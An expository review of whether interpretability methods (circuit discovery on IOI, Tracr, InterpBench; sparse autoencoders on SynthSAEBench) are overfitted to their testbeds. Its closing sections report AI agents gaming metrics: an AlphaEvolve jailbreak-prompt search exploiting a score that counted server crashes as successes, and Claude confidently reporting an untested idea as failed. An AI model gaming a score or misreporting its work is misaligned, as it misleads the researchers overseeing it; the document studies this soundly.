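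The circuits were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching, a median of 89 per cent of the components chosen for a single prompt belonged to the task's circuit. But ablating that circuit reduced accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. With a second method, relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. When Li and Subramani used single MLP neurons as the units, the difference rose to between 27 and 29 points, but only about 4 per cent of the neurons chosen for a prompt were in the task's circuit. IOI was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit did not change accuracy on IOI.

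They also measured the overlap between circuits, dividing the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the circuits from the two discovery methods had an overlap of only 0.23. With EAP-IG alone, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. If Wang and colleagues had started from a different method, the field might have a different reference circuit.

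Li and Subramani's results don't show that the hand-made IOI circuit is equally unspecific. They did not test GPT-2 Small, and much of the overlap they found came from MLPs, which the IOI circuit leaves out. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLPs. The attention heads in the published GPT-2 Small circuits overlap much less. Only two of the eight greater-than heads are also in the IOI circuit, and chance would give about 1.4 (8 × 26/144). Li and Subramani also acknowledge that the overlap may be real, since a model could reuse the same operations for many tasks. Their results are indirect evidence about overfitting. They show that a method can find components that matter for IOI without finding any that are specific to it, and a developer who tests on only one task can't tell whether this has happened.

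### Why work stays on IOI

Some of the reasons for testing on the IOI circuit are good. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and a script can generate the prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) adds that the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a literature to compare results with. The human circuit also sorts its heads into seven classes, which helps researchers diagnose a method. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the logit difference, it found no negative name movers. A score alone would have shown that some heads were missing, but not which kind. The human circuit is also a strong baseline, despite its gaps. Hsu and colleagues found that the manual circuits were more faithful than circuits of the same size produced by CD-T and attribution patching.

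Wang and colleagues compared their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where studying one species closely leads to discoveries about others. The comparison seems to me a fair defence of studying IOI, but a weaker defence of using IOI to rank methods.

Researchers also use IOI because it is convenient. Many discovery methods need prompts in pairs, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. For IOI, one half might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the other "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The second sentence has the same structure but no correct answer, so any difference in the model's activations comes from the names. Such pairs are freely available for IOI, but for an ordinary question-and-answer dataset, someone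 has to write the second half of each pair and line it up with the first. Seth and colleagues say this bottleneck has kept circuit discovery "largely confined to the canonical task set". They have an interest in saying so, because their software, CircuitKIT, automates the pairing, but their own library supports the claim. It contains 13 discovery algorithms, and they had validated seven of them only on IOI in GPT-2.

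Results from two studies may not be comparable even when both use the IOI task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that GPT-2 Small gets 79.7 per cent of the paper's IOI prompts right, while Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. The two studies probably used different prompts or counted success differently.

A famous answer key is also a problem because language models can now carry out interpretability research and may already know the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, including the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and specific head numbers. The answer cites published work and tutorials for those numbers (it wrongly credits the original paper to Anthropic; the lead authors were at Redwood Research). Both induction heads it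 gives as examples are in the key. An agent with this knowledge could score well on IOI without examining the network, and testing it on new prompts from the same templates would not reveal this.

### What would show that someone tuned a method to IOI?

The most convincing evidence of overfitting to IOI would come from tuning one copy of a discovery method on IOI and another on a mixture of different tasks, with the same number of trials, then comparing them on IOI and on tasks that neither had used. If the IOI-tuned copy did better on IOI but worse on the new tasks, tuning to IOI would be the likely cause, because the copies would differ only in what they were tuned on. A development log would also help if it listed every setting the developers tried and the IOI score that made them keep or reject it. Finding only that a method does worse on a new task is weaker evidence, since the new task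 may be harder.

None of the studies described here reports such an experiment or log. Hsu and colleagues come closest, admitting that they still put some effort into tuning CD-T's heuristics, such as how many heads to select in each round. They found their IOI circuit with 25 prompts and evaluated it on 100 others, which guards against tuning to particular prompts but not to the task. They don't say which tasks guided the tuning or how much it helped.

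Conmy and colleagues showed that tuning can greatly change a method's score. Several of their tasks seemed to need particular prompts and metrics before a method scored well. On both Tracr programs, for example, switching to zero ablation turned a poor ACDC result into a perfect one. They published both results, but if a developer reported only the perfect one, readers could not tell how she had chosen the setting.

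## Do methods that recover compiled circuits also work on trained models?

Tracr compiles a known circuit into a model, so the answer key doesn't have the uncertainty of the IOI one. But compiled models differ so much from trained ones that a method could find every compiled circuit and still fail on a language model.

### How Tracr builds a model

Programmers write Tracr's input in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers can compute. RASP has two kinds of instruction. An elementwise instruction applies the same function at every position of the input, as an MLP does. For each position, a select-aggregate instruction selects a set of positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

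One program by Lindner and colleagues sorts a list of numbers in which no number repeats. Given "3, 1, 2", it works as follows:

1. For each number, count how many numbers in the list are smaller. The counts are 2, 0 and 1.
2. Treat each count as the number's place in the sorted list, starting from 0.
3. Fill each place with the number whose count matches it. The result is 1, 2, 3.

Tracr turns this program into weights in six steps:

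1. It draws a graph of the program. The input numbers determine the counts, and the counts, positions and numbers together determine the output.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. In a list of three, a count can be 0, 1 or 2.
3. It translates each instruction into a ready-made block. Counting takes an attention head and an MLP, and moving the numbers takes another head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that the model computes each variable before using it. Here the first layer counts and the second layer's attention head moves the numbers. The second MLP does nothing.
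5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

The fifth step makes the circuit much easier to find. In the compiled model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark for "x", and one holds the fraction. No two variables overlap, so there is no superposition, and changing one variable leaves the others intact. Most of the weights are zero, and the unused components have no effect. The model also performs only one task, so it has no components serving other purposes that a discovery method could wrongly include in the circuit.

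Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which can force variables to overlap. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that this does not change the model's structure, and that components that were entirely zero stay zero.

### What a perfect score tells a developer

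Several methods have recovered compiled circuits perfectly. ACDC did so with zero ablation, and the three methods that Miller and colleagues tested did so once the researchers had redefined one circuit. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) reports another perfect result for a method that learns which neurons to keep.

They compiled four programs that each take a sequence of four symbols. One copies the sequence, one reverses it, one swaps its ends, and one repeats its last symbol. They claim in the main text that the method recovered every neuron in the compiled circuits, but in the appendix they state this only for the first three programs. Once compiled, the fourth program gave the right answer only 42 per cent of the time, and the method's circuit faithfully reproduced that behaviour.

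Developers can't use a test to rank methods that all score perfectly on it, or to tell whether a change to one of them helped. Suppose one method would find 90 per cent of the important connections in a language model and another would find 40 per cent. If both score 100 per cent on Tracr, a developer learns only that both can handle very easy cases. The test is still useful for catching bugs, since a method that misses a circuit in a one-layer model is probably faulty.

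Mondorf and colleagues then applied their method to a trained model with 58 million parameters, where the correct circuit was much harder to determine. For the copying task, a strong penalty on circuit size kept 2.2 per cent of the activations and gave a faithfulness of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a weak penalty kept 29.8 per cent and gave 0.999. Zero ablation and average ablation also produced noticeably different circuits for the simpler tasks. Five runs with different random seeds found the same circuit for one of the tasks, but agreement between runs can't show that the circuit is correct.

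Mondorf and colleagues also used different settings for the two kinds of model. On most of the compiled programs, they trained for 50 passes through the data, starting from a mask value of 1.0. For copying in the trained model, they used 500 passes, a starting value of 0.05 and a learning rate ten times smaller, which they picked by random search. The perfect scores therefore came from a different configuration than their main results.

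*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui) also tests compiled models, but its main comparison with rival methods uses the three hand-traced circuits. Researchers who want to rank methods must therefore choose between compiled circuits, which are known with certainty but too easy to recover, and hand-traced circuits, which are harder to recover but may be wrong.

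### Training a network to contain a known circuit

With the InterpBench benchmark, Gupta and colleagues tried to create more natural networks whose circuits are still known with certainty. It has 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the intended circuit comes from a Tracr program, and for the last it is a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Instead of compiling the weights, Gupta and colleagues train an ordinary transformer and penalise it whenever its internal computation departs from the intended circuit.

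They start by assigning each part of the circuit to a component of the new network. Then they train the network on three losses:

- The interchange loss compares the network with the program after the same substitution in both. Take the program for the fraction of "x" tokens, with "xacx" as the input. If the marks for "x" come from a second input, "axxa", the program outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The network must give the same output when the component assigned to the marks receives its activation from "axxa".
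- The strictness loss covers components outside the circuit. When one of them receives its activation from another input, the network's output must stay correct for the original input.
- The behaviour loss checks that the network gives the right output when nobody intervenes.

Earlier researchers had used the first and third losses without the second, the strictness loss. A network can satisfy those two while components outside the intended circuit still affect its output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the component assigned to this does so correctly. Two other components could add x and subtract x. Because they cancel out, the network passes both of the older tests, but replacing the activation of either one changes the answer. A discovery method would be right to include these two components, but they would be marked as errors under the answer key. The strictness loss penalises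 such a network. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main Tracr-based models until they passed the interchange and strictness tests on every validation example.

The resulting weights look much more natural. For the fraction program, Gupta and colleagues compared each network's weight distribution with that of a normally trained one, using a measure that is zero when two distributions match. The compiled model scored 6.87 and the InterpBench model 0.16. They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network at a range of thresholds and tracked accuracy as ACDC removed components. Averaged over five programs, the InterpBench models' accuracies correlated at 0.80 with those of the normally trained models, against 0.57 for the compiled ones. Circuits were generally harder for ACDC to recover in the InterpBench models than in the compiled ones, which left more room for methods to differ.

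### How certain is the new answer key?

Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench models by replacing activations with those from another input, and each model's circuit is correct for that kind of ablation. The circuit is also largely correct when they replace a single component's activation with its average, but it can fail under zero ablation. In the model that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75 per cent of the outputs.

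The true circuit can also fail when everything outside it is ablated at once, which is how researchers usually measure faithfulness. Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside each true circuit with their averages. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in two of the 16 models but fell to 63 per cent in a model that only has to copy its input. In the fraction model, no output stayed within 0.05 of the correct value. They note that such a large intervention pushes a network into states it never normally reaches. A developer who tuned a method for faithfulness on these models might therefore make it worse at recovering the known circuits.

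Even so, these circuits are much more distinct from the rest of the model than the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small is. In the InterpBench version of IOI, substituting the activation of a typical component in the circuit changed 99 per cent of the outputs, and doing so for any component outside it changed no more than 0.1 per cent. In GPT-2 Small, the same substitution changed an average of 2.8 per cent of outputs for components in the published circuit and 0.9 per cent for those outside it. The GPT-2 Small averages exclude the first layer's MLP, which is not in the published circuit even though substituting its activation changed 99.9 per cent of the outputs.

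### Which methods did best on InterpBench?

Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on the 16 main Tracr-based models, scoring each by how well it ranked the true connections. ACDC and EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching (EAP), scored highest. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen plain EAP score 91 per cent of the time. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

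Conmy and colleagues found no clear winner when they compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, on hand-traced circuits and a few compiled ones. On InterpBench, ACDC did better than the version of subnetwork probing that scores whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). Its advantage over the version that scores connections was less certain, because p was 0.028 and the study compared ten pairs of methods.

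Plain EAP may have done badly because of how Gupta and colleagues built their models. EAP relies on gradients, which indicate how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. The researchers found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to pass every test. If so, EAP's poor result is better evidence about these networks than about how useful EAP is on language models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are tiny and that each implements only one algorithm, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

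### Two scores for a circuit

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues allows a direct comparison because it includes four language models and a synthetic model trained much like those in InterpBench. The synthetic model has six layers of four heads each and performs IOI. Its circuit is known, so they score each method on this model by AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which Conmy and colleagues also used to score ACDC.

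AUROC measures how often a true connection outscores a false one. Suppose a method gives two true connections scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three false ones scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The true connection scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring should average 0.5, but the random baseline on the synthetic model averaged 0.44 over three seeds, which gives some idea of the noise.

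The circuits in the language models are unknown, so Mueller and colleagues use their distance based on faithfulness there instead. This circuit-model distance (CMD) is

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1,

where C_k is the circuit made of the top share k of connections and f is its faithfulness. The ten circuit sizes range from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and straight lines join the results.

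This gives large circuits most of the weight. The circuits with 20 and 50 per cent of the connections account for 0.6 of the total weight, while all the circuits with 1 per cent or fewer account for 0.014. The published IOI circuit has only about 3 per cent of GPT-2 Small's connections, so CMD depends mostly on circuits many times larger than those researchers usually want to study. If every circuit short of the full network recovered nothing, CMD would be 0.75, which is about what random circuits score.

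### Comparing the rankings

Mueller and colleagues tested these methods on the synthetic model and on IOI in both GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5:

- Exact edge activation patching, and EAP, which approximates it. They tried EAP with averages, with activations from altered prompts, and with constants learned from data.
- EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the original prompt and the altered one. It can interpolate either the inputs or the activations.
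- Node attribution patching (NAP) scores individual neurons instead of connections. NAP-IG is its refined version.
- Information flow routes keep a connection when the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next, without any ablation.
- Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns the probability that each connection belongs to the circuit.

The table gives their scores, with each method's rank in parentheses. Tied methods share the average of their ranks.

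| Method | Synthetic model, AUROC (higher is better) | IOI in GPT-2 Small, CMD (lower is better) | IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge activation patching | 0.28 (10) | 0.02 (1) | 0.49 (9) |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 (2) | 0.29 (7) | 0.18 (6) |
| EAP, altered prompts | 0.73 (5) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.15 (4) |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 (3) | 0.30 (8) | 0.16 (5) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 (6.5) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.02 (2) |
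| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 (1) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.01 (1) |
| NAP | 0.30 (9) | 0.38 (9) | 0.33 (8) |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 (8) | 0.27 (6) | 0.20 (7) |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 (6.5) | 0.42 (10) | 0.69 (10) |
| UGS | 0.74 (4) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.03 (3) |
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Information flow routes did much better on the synthetic model than on trained ones. On the synthetic model, they tied with the input version of EAP-IG, the best method overall in the benchmark, but they came last on IOI in both language models. In two larger models, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, they did worse on IOI than random circuits, even though Mueller and colleagues had built these circuits with a different selection rule because the standard one worked badly for this method.

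Exact edge activation patching shows the opposite pattern, doing worse than random on the synthetic model but getting the best score in GPT-2 Small. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on their small models will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Exact patching looks like a counterexample, at least on GPT-2 Small, although a low CMD doesn't prove that it found the right circuit.

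A Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. The calculation subtracts the average rank, 5.5, from each method's rank on each testbed, then multiplies the two differences. Exact patching has rank 10 on the synthetic model and rank 1 on GPT-2 Small, so its product is (10 − 5.5) × (1 − 5.5) = −20.25. The products for the other nine methods add up to +17.5, so the total is −2.75. Dividing by 79.7, which adjusts for the spread of the ranks, gives a correlation of −0.03.

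The same calculation for the other pairs of testbeds, and for some alternative choices, gives:

| Pair of testbeds | All ten methods | Without exact patching | All ten, using CPR for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic model and GPT-2 Small | −0.03 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| Synthetic model and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

Mueller and colleagues' second measure, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the faithfulness curve. Circuits therefore score higher when they favor the right answer by a larger margin, even if that margin exceeds the full model's.

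Which model is the outlier depends on the metric and the methods included. With all ten methods and CMD, the synthetic model agrees much better with Qwen-2.5 than with GPT-2 Small. One might expect this if years of testing methods on GPT-2 Small had favored those that suit it. But without exact patching, the two language models agree closely and the synthetic model is the outlier. The same is true with CPR.

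### Is this overfitting?

The disagreement could also arise because the comparison covers only ten methods, seven of which are versions of attribution patching. With ten methods, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to pass the usual significance test, and even the highest correlation in the first column barely passes.

Rounding also affects these correlations. Four methods share a score of 0.03 on GPT-2 Small, and two share 0.71 on the synthetic model. The correlation between these two testbeds stays between −0.19 and 0.10 however the ties are broken. But exact patching ranks first on GPT-2 Small only because it scored 0.02 instead of 0.03. Treating it as tied with the four methods at 0.03 raises the correlation between GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 from 0.47 to 0.65, which is also the correlation between the synthetic model and Qwen-2.5. So the evidence that GPT-2 is unusual depends partly on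 a score difference of 0.01.

Methods are also scored with different metrics on the synthetic model and the language models. AUROC rewards a method for ranking the true connections above all others, while CMD rewards large circuits that match the model's margin. Geng and colleagues found that the wrong circuit can score higher on faithfulness even in small models with known mechanisms, so some disagreement between the metrics is likely even if each method works equally well on every model. Rankings also change with the metric within a single model. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, exact patching ranks ninth of ten by CMD but third by CPR. EAP with altered prompts ranks fourth by CMD and last by CPR, slightly below random circuits.

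A single synthetic model can also be unusual. ACDC and exact patching both ablate connections, but ACDC was among the best methods on the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues tested, while exact patching was the worst on the one that Mueller and colleagues built. This comparison is imperfect because ACDC removes connections one after another, while exact patching scores each separately. Still, a researcher who saw only one of these results could reach the wrong conclusion about whether real ablations beat gradient estimates.

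None of this explains why exact patching did so much worse on Qwen-2.5 than on GPT-2 Small, when the task and the scoring method were the same. The gap is too large to be a rounding error, and it was just as wide on the benchmark's private test set, at 0.48 against 0.01. Poor performance on the task doesn't explain it either, because Qwen-2.5 gave the right name on 99 per cent of the prompts, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-2 Small.

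Mueller and colleagues suspect that the small sample was the cause. This is possible, because with few prompts a connection that matters on average can easily look unimportant. Running EAP on the same sample would show whether they are right.

They also point out that exact patching scores each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. Suppose two connections carry the same signal and either is enough. Removing just one has no effect, so both get a score of zero, and a circuit that leaves out both will fail. If Qwen-2.5 has more of this duplication than GPT-2 Small, exact patching would do worse there. But GPT-2 Small also has this kind of duplication, in its backup name movers, and exact patching still did well on that model. EAP-IG also scores connections separately, yet it was the best method on Qwen-2.5.

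IPE, a 2025 shared-task entry that scores whole paths through the network instead of single connections, shows the same pattern. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 Small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, which makes it less likely that the drop in performance was an accident of how Mueller and colleagues ran one baseline. The result doesn't show whether the two methods share a weakness or whether someone tuned either of them to GPT-2.

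The problem seems to come from the model more than the task. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, exact patching again came ninth of ten, with a CMD of 0.36. The rankings of all ten methods correlate at 0.88 between Qwen-2.5's two tasks, but at 0.47 between the two models on IOI. A developer who tested exact patching on new tasks in GPT-2 Small might have missed the problem.

The results for most of the other methods don't suggest that GPT-2 Small is a misleading testbed. Mueller and colleagues could run seven of the ten methods on all four language models. For those seven, the IOI ranking in GPT-2 Small has a correlation of 0.93 with the rankings in Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, and 0.96 with the ranking in Llama-3.1. Any tuning to GPT-2 at the expense of other models apparently didn't change the order of these methods, but it could have inflated all seven scores by a similar amount.

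Exact patching also has few settings to tune. A developer can choose the prompts, the ablation and the rule for turning scores into a circuit, but the method measures the effect of each ablation directly. UGS has more settings, and Mueller and colleagues chose one of them by trying six values on validation data, yet its CMD on IOI was 0.03 in both GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5. If tuning were the main cause of the differences, we would expect UGS's performance to drop more than exact patching's when the model changes.

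These scores are therefore good evidence that a method's performance can depend heavily on the testbed, but weak evidence of overfitting. Mueller and colleagues reported only AUROC for the synthetic model, so calculating CMD for it too would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. Running every method on the same prompts would show how much comes from sample size. If exact patching still did well only on GPT-2 Small, the next step would be to check whether its users had chosen their prompts and ablations based on its results on that model.

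## What happens when sparse autoencoders are tuned on synthetic data?

Researchers who make synthetic data for testing SAEs choose how many features it contains, how often each occurs and how much they overlap. An SAE tuned on data made with one set of choices may work well only on data like it.

### The toy model of superposition

The toy model by Elhage and colleagues was an early test of this kind. Its input x is a list of feature values, most of them 0 and the rest between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, then tries to recover it:

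x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, b is a list of learned offsets, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. Suppose only feature 1 is active in the pentagon network, with a value of 1. Before the offset, feature 1 reads as 1, its two neighbours as 0.31 and the other two features as −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and an offset of −0.31 removes the neighbours' false readings but also lowers feature 1's reading to 0.69. This works only if neighbours are rarely active together. If both of feature 1's neighbours have a value of 1, feature 1 reads as 0.31 after the offset, even though it is absent.

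The model is well suited to testing methods that extract features because it is tiny, it contains the superposition that these methods are meant to undo, and the columns of W are the true features. But it is also very simple. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) note in *SynthSAEBench* that some SAE research uses toy experiments with fewer than ten independent features, and that many papers build their own synthetic data, which makes their results hard to compare.

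### Sixteen thousand known features

SynthSAEBench is their attempt at a larger, shared test. It has 16,384 features, each with a fixed direction in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small. It generates an activation in four steps:

1. Draw a normally distributed number for each feature. The feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, so a threshold of 1.645 gives a 5 per cent chance. The numbers share 25 random factors, which makes some features tend to fire together. The most common feature has a 40 per cent chance of firing and the rarest 0.05 per cent.
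2. Give each firing feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5.
3. Apply the hierarchy. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". At most one of a parent's children can fire at a time.
4. Multiply each firing feature's direction by its strength, and add up the results and a constant offset.

About 34 features are active in an average sample, but the SAE receives only the 768 numbers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they assume language models also have more features than any SAE has latents. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

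The benchmark has two main scores for how well an SAE recovers the features. One of them, F1, measures whether latents fire at the right times. The benchmark pairs each latent with the feature whose direction is closest, then combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature fires) and recall (the share of the feature's firings that occur when the latent fires). Suppose a feature fires 100 times and its latent fires 90 times, 80 of them when the feature fires. Precision is 80/90, recall is 80/100, and F1 is 2 × 80/(90 + 100) = 0.84. The benchmark averages F1 over all latents.

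The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether latents point in the right directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature to maximize total cosine similarity, then averages the pairs' similarities. Suppose latent 1 has a similarity of 0.9 to feature A and 0.8 to feature B, and latent 2 has 0.85 to A and 0.2 to B. Pairing latent 1 with B and latent 2 with A gives the higher total, so the MCC is (0.8 + 0.85)/2 = 0.825. F1 would pair both latents with A. An SAE with many copies of one good latent could therefore get a high F1, but its MCC would be low.

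Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five SAE designs, and none came close to a perfect score. The best was the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the activation from its first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents separately, as well as from the full set. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression probes, simple classifiers trained on labels showing when each feature fires, reached 0.97.

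### Better reconstruction with worse features

The Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed activations better than any other design, but its F1 and MCC were poor. A standard SAE scores all its latents once, against the original activation. Matching Pursuit works in rounds:

1. Pick the latent that best matches the activation.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
3. Pick the latent that best matches what is left, and repeat until the allowed number of rounds is used up.

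Each round can only reduce the error, even if it picks a latent whose feature is absent. Suppose the remaining error comes from feature C, which has a strength of 4 and no latent of its own. The latent for another feature, B, has a cosine similarity of 0.25 to C. Using that latent removes 0.25 × 4 = 1 unit along B's direction, which cuts the squared error from 16 to 15 even though B is absent. Training also reinforces this, because it adjusts the latents to reduce the reconstruction error, whether or not they match true features.

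If this is what happens, more overlap between features should help Matching Pursuit reconstruct the activations while making its latents worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. For random directions, their formula gives an average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour of about 0.25 in 256 dimensions and 0.1 in 1,536. As overlap increased, the other designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better, but its F1 and MCC fell.

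This is direct evidence of metric exploitation, although by the training procedure rather than a developer. A developer who compared designs by reconstruction alone would have chosen the wrong one, and on a language model she would have had no ground truth to check her choice against.

### An AI agent tunes an SAE overnight

Chanin then gave the benchmark to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, with instructions to improve the scores. He describes this in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post from March 2026. Claude ran in a loop on a server. In each pass it came up with an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally added or removed ideas in a file of instructions.

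F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the probes. MCC also rose, from 0.78 to 0.84, so the SAE had not simply duplicated its best latents. Chanin estimates that an SAE of this width can reach an MCC of only about 0.87, even with perfect information about which features are active.

Five changes produced the final SAE:

| Change | How it works | Where it came from |
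|---|---|---|
| Falling number of active latents | Training starts with more active latents than the target and gradually reduces them | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
| Separated Matryoshka levels | Each smaller set of latents learns from its own error and that of the full set, but not from the sets in between | An option in Chanin's code that he hinted at |
| LISTA encoder | The SAE corrects its first estimate using the reconstruction error | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
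| TERM loss | Training gives more weight to samples with a large error (a very small gain) | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sorting by frequency | The latents that fire most often go into the smallest Matryoshka sets | Chanin |

The LISTA encoder impressed Chanin most. Suppose two latents have a similarity of 0.6 and only the first one's feature is active, at strength 1. A simple encoder gives activations of 1 and 0.6, so the reconstruction contains 0.6 too much of the second latent's direction. The LISTA encoder projects this error onto both latents and subtracts 30 per cent of each projection from that latent's activation. The first activation falls to 0.89 and the second to 0.42, so the false activation shrinks much more than the true one.

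Like Matching Pursuit, this encoder uses what the first estimate left unexplained, and it can fail in the same way. With more than three rounds of correction, or with a learned step size instead of the fixed 0.3, the SAE reconstructed better but tracked the true features less well. Claude's final version used one round. The benchmark's known features made this metric exploitation visible, but they were also used in choosing the number of rounds and the step size, and the best values for these 16,384 features may not be best elsewhere.

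Bart Bussmann, who led the work that introduced Matryoshka SAEs, replied that his own Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same task two weeks earlier with a different method. The method checks whether each active latent helps the reconstruction and switches off those that don't, which removes about a third of the active latents. Because it runs after training, it changes when latents fire but not their directions, so it cannot raise the MCC. Bussmann had not tested it on language models either.

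### How much of the gain would carry over?

Chanin wrote in the comments that many of the high scores were probably "just Claude over-optimizing for this specific synthetic model". He had no direct evidence for this, but this kind of overfitting is plausible.

Picking the luckiest runs probably explains little of the gain. In the original paper, five runs of the same SAE with different random seeds gave nearly identical F1 scores for most designs, so keeping the best of a few dozen runs would not add 0.07. Fresh samples are easy to generate, but testing on them would not reveal whether an SAE was tuned to the testbed, because every sample has the same directions, trees and frequencies.

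Claude's five changes could be tuned to the synthetic model even though they are simple. Bertran and colleagues argued that a method with a short description can encode few quirks of the test data, and these changes fit in a small table. Their brevity limits how closely the method can fit a particular sample. But a short instruction such as "use a step size of 0.3" may still suit only one synthetic model.

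The best check would be whether the changes improve SAEs trained on language models. Chanin tried this with *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for such SAEs, and got no clear answer. The LISTA encoder seemed to break at a step size of 0.3, and with smaller steps he could not tell an improvement from noise. He estimated that testing a single change properly could easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. He still thought sorting by frequency was almost certainly an improvement. No later test seems to have settled the question.

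The best evidence of testbed-specific tuning in this case is that the 0.3 step size failed, but this evidence is weak because Chanin reports no scores for that step size. The experiment also had no control, such as a second SAE that Claude had tuned on several synthetic models with the same number of runs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer some evidence that results on SynthSAEBench carry over to language models. In both settings, for example, Matryoshka SAEs have better latents than their reconstruction would suggest, while Matching Pursuit SAEs have worse ones. But researchers developed these designs before the benchmark existed. The agreement suggests that the benchmark can rank such designs, but it is little evidence of how well the benchmark ranks designs tuned on it.

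### What is different when an agent does the tuning?

An agent can run experiments continuously, so it can try many more variants than a person would. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) shows how this can inflate a score. To improve probes that detect attempts to misuse Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. If these had been equally good and their errors independent, the best score would have been about 3.5 standard deviations too high by chance.

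The error on the validation data fell sharply early in the search, but the researchers attribute much of this to luck, because some random seeds happened to suit the score they used. The new probes improved less on separate test data than the validation scores had suggested. This is more direct evidence of overfitting than Chanin's suspicion, since the researchers had data that the search never used. Some of the gain was real, because the search still closed about half the gap on the test data between the original probe and the best possible performance. The researchers reduced the noise by testing each design with several seeds.

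In a comment on Chanin's post, one of these researchers suspected that many of the gains claimed for automated research are noise. They cited an automated search by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose last improvement came from changing the random seed. Chanin agreed that such searches probably pick up a lot of noise, and that his own had too, but he thought they were still worthwhile if one idea in ten proved valuable.

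Agents can also exploit a flawed score. When the Gemini researchers used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that would bypass a model's safeguards, it sometimes wrote prompts so long that they crashed the server. The score counted a missing response as a success, so the researchers changed the score to count missing responses as failures.

Some errors come from how an agent interprets its results. In one of Chanin's experiments, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea did not work. Claude also tended to keep building on the first changes that seemed to help, which can worsen overfitting because an early lucky result then influences all the later work.

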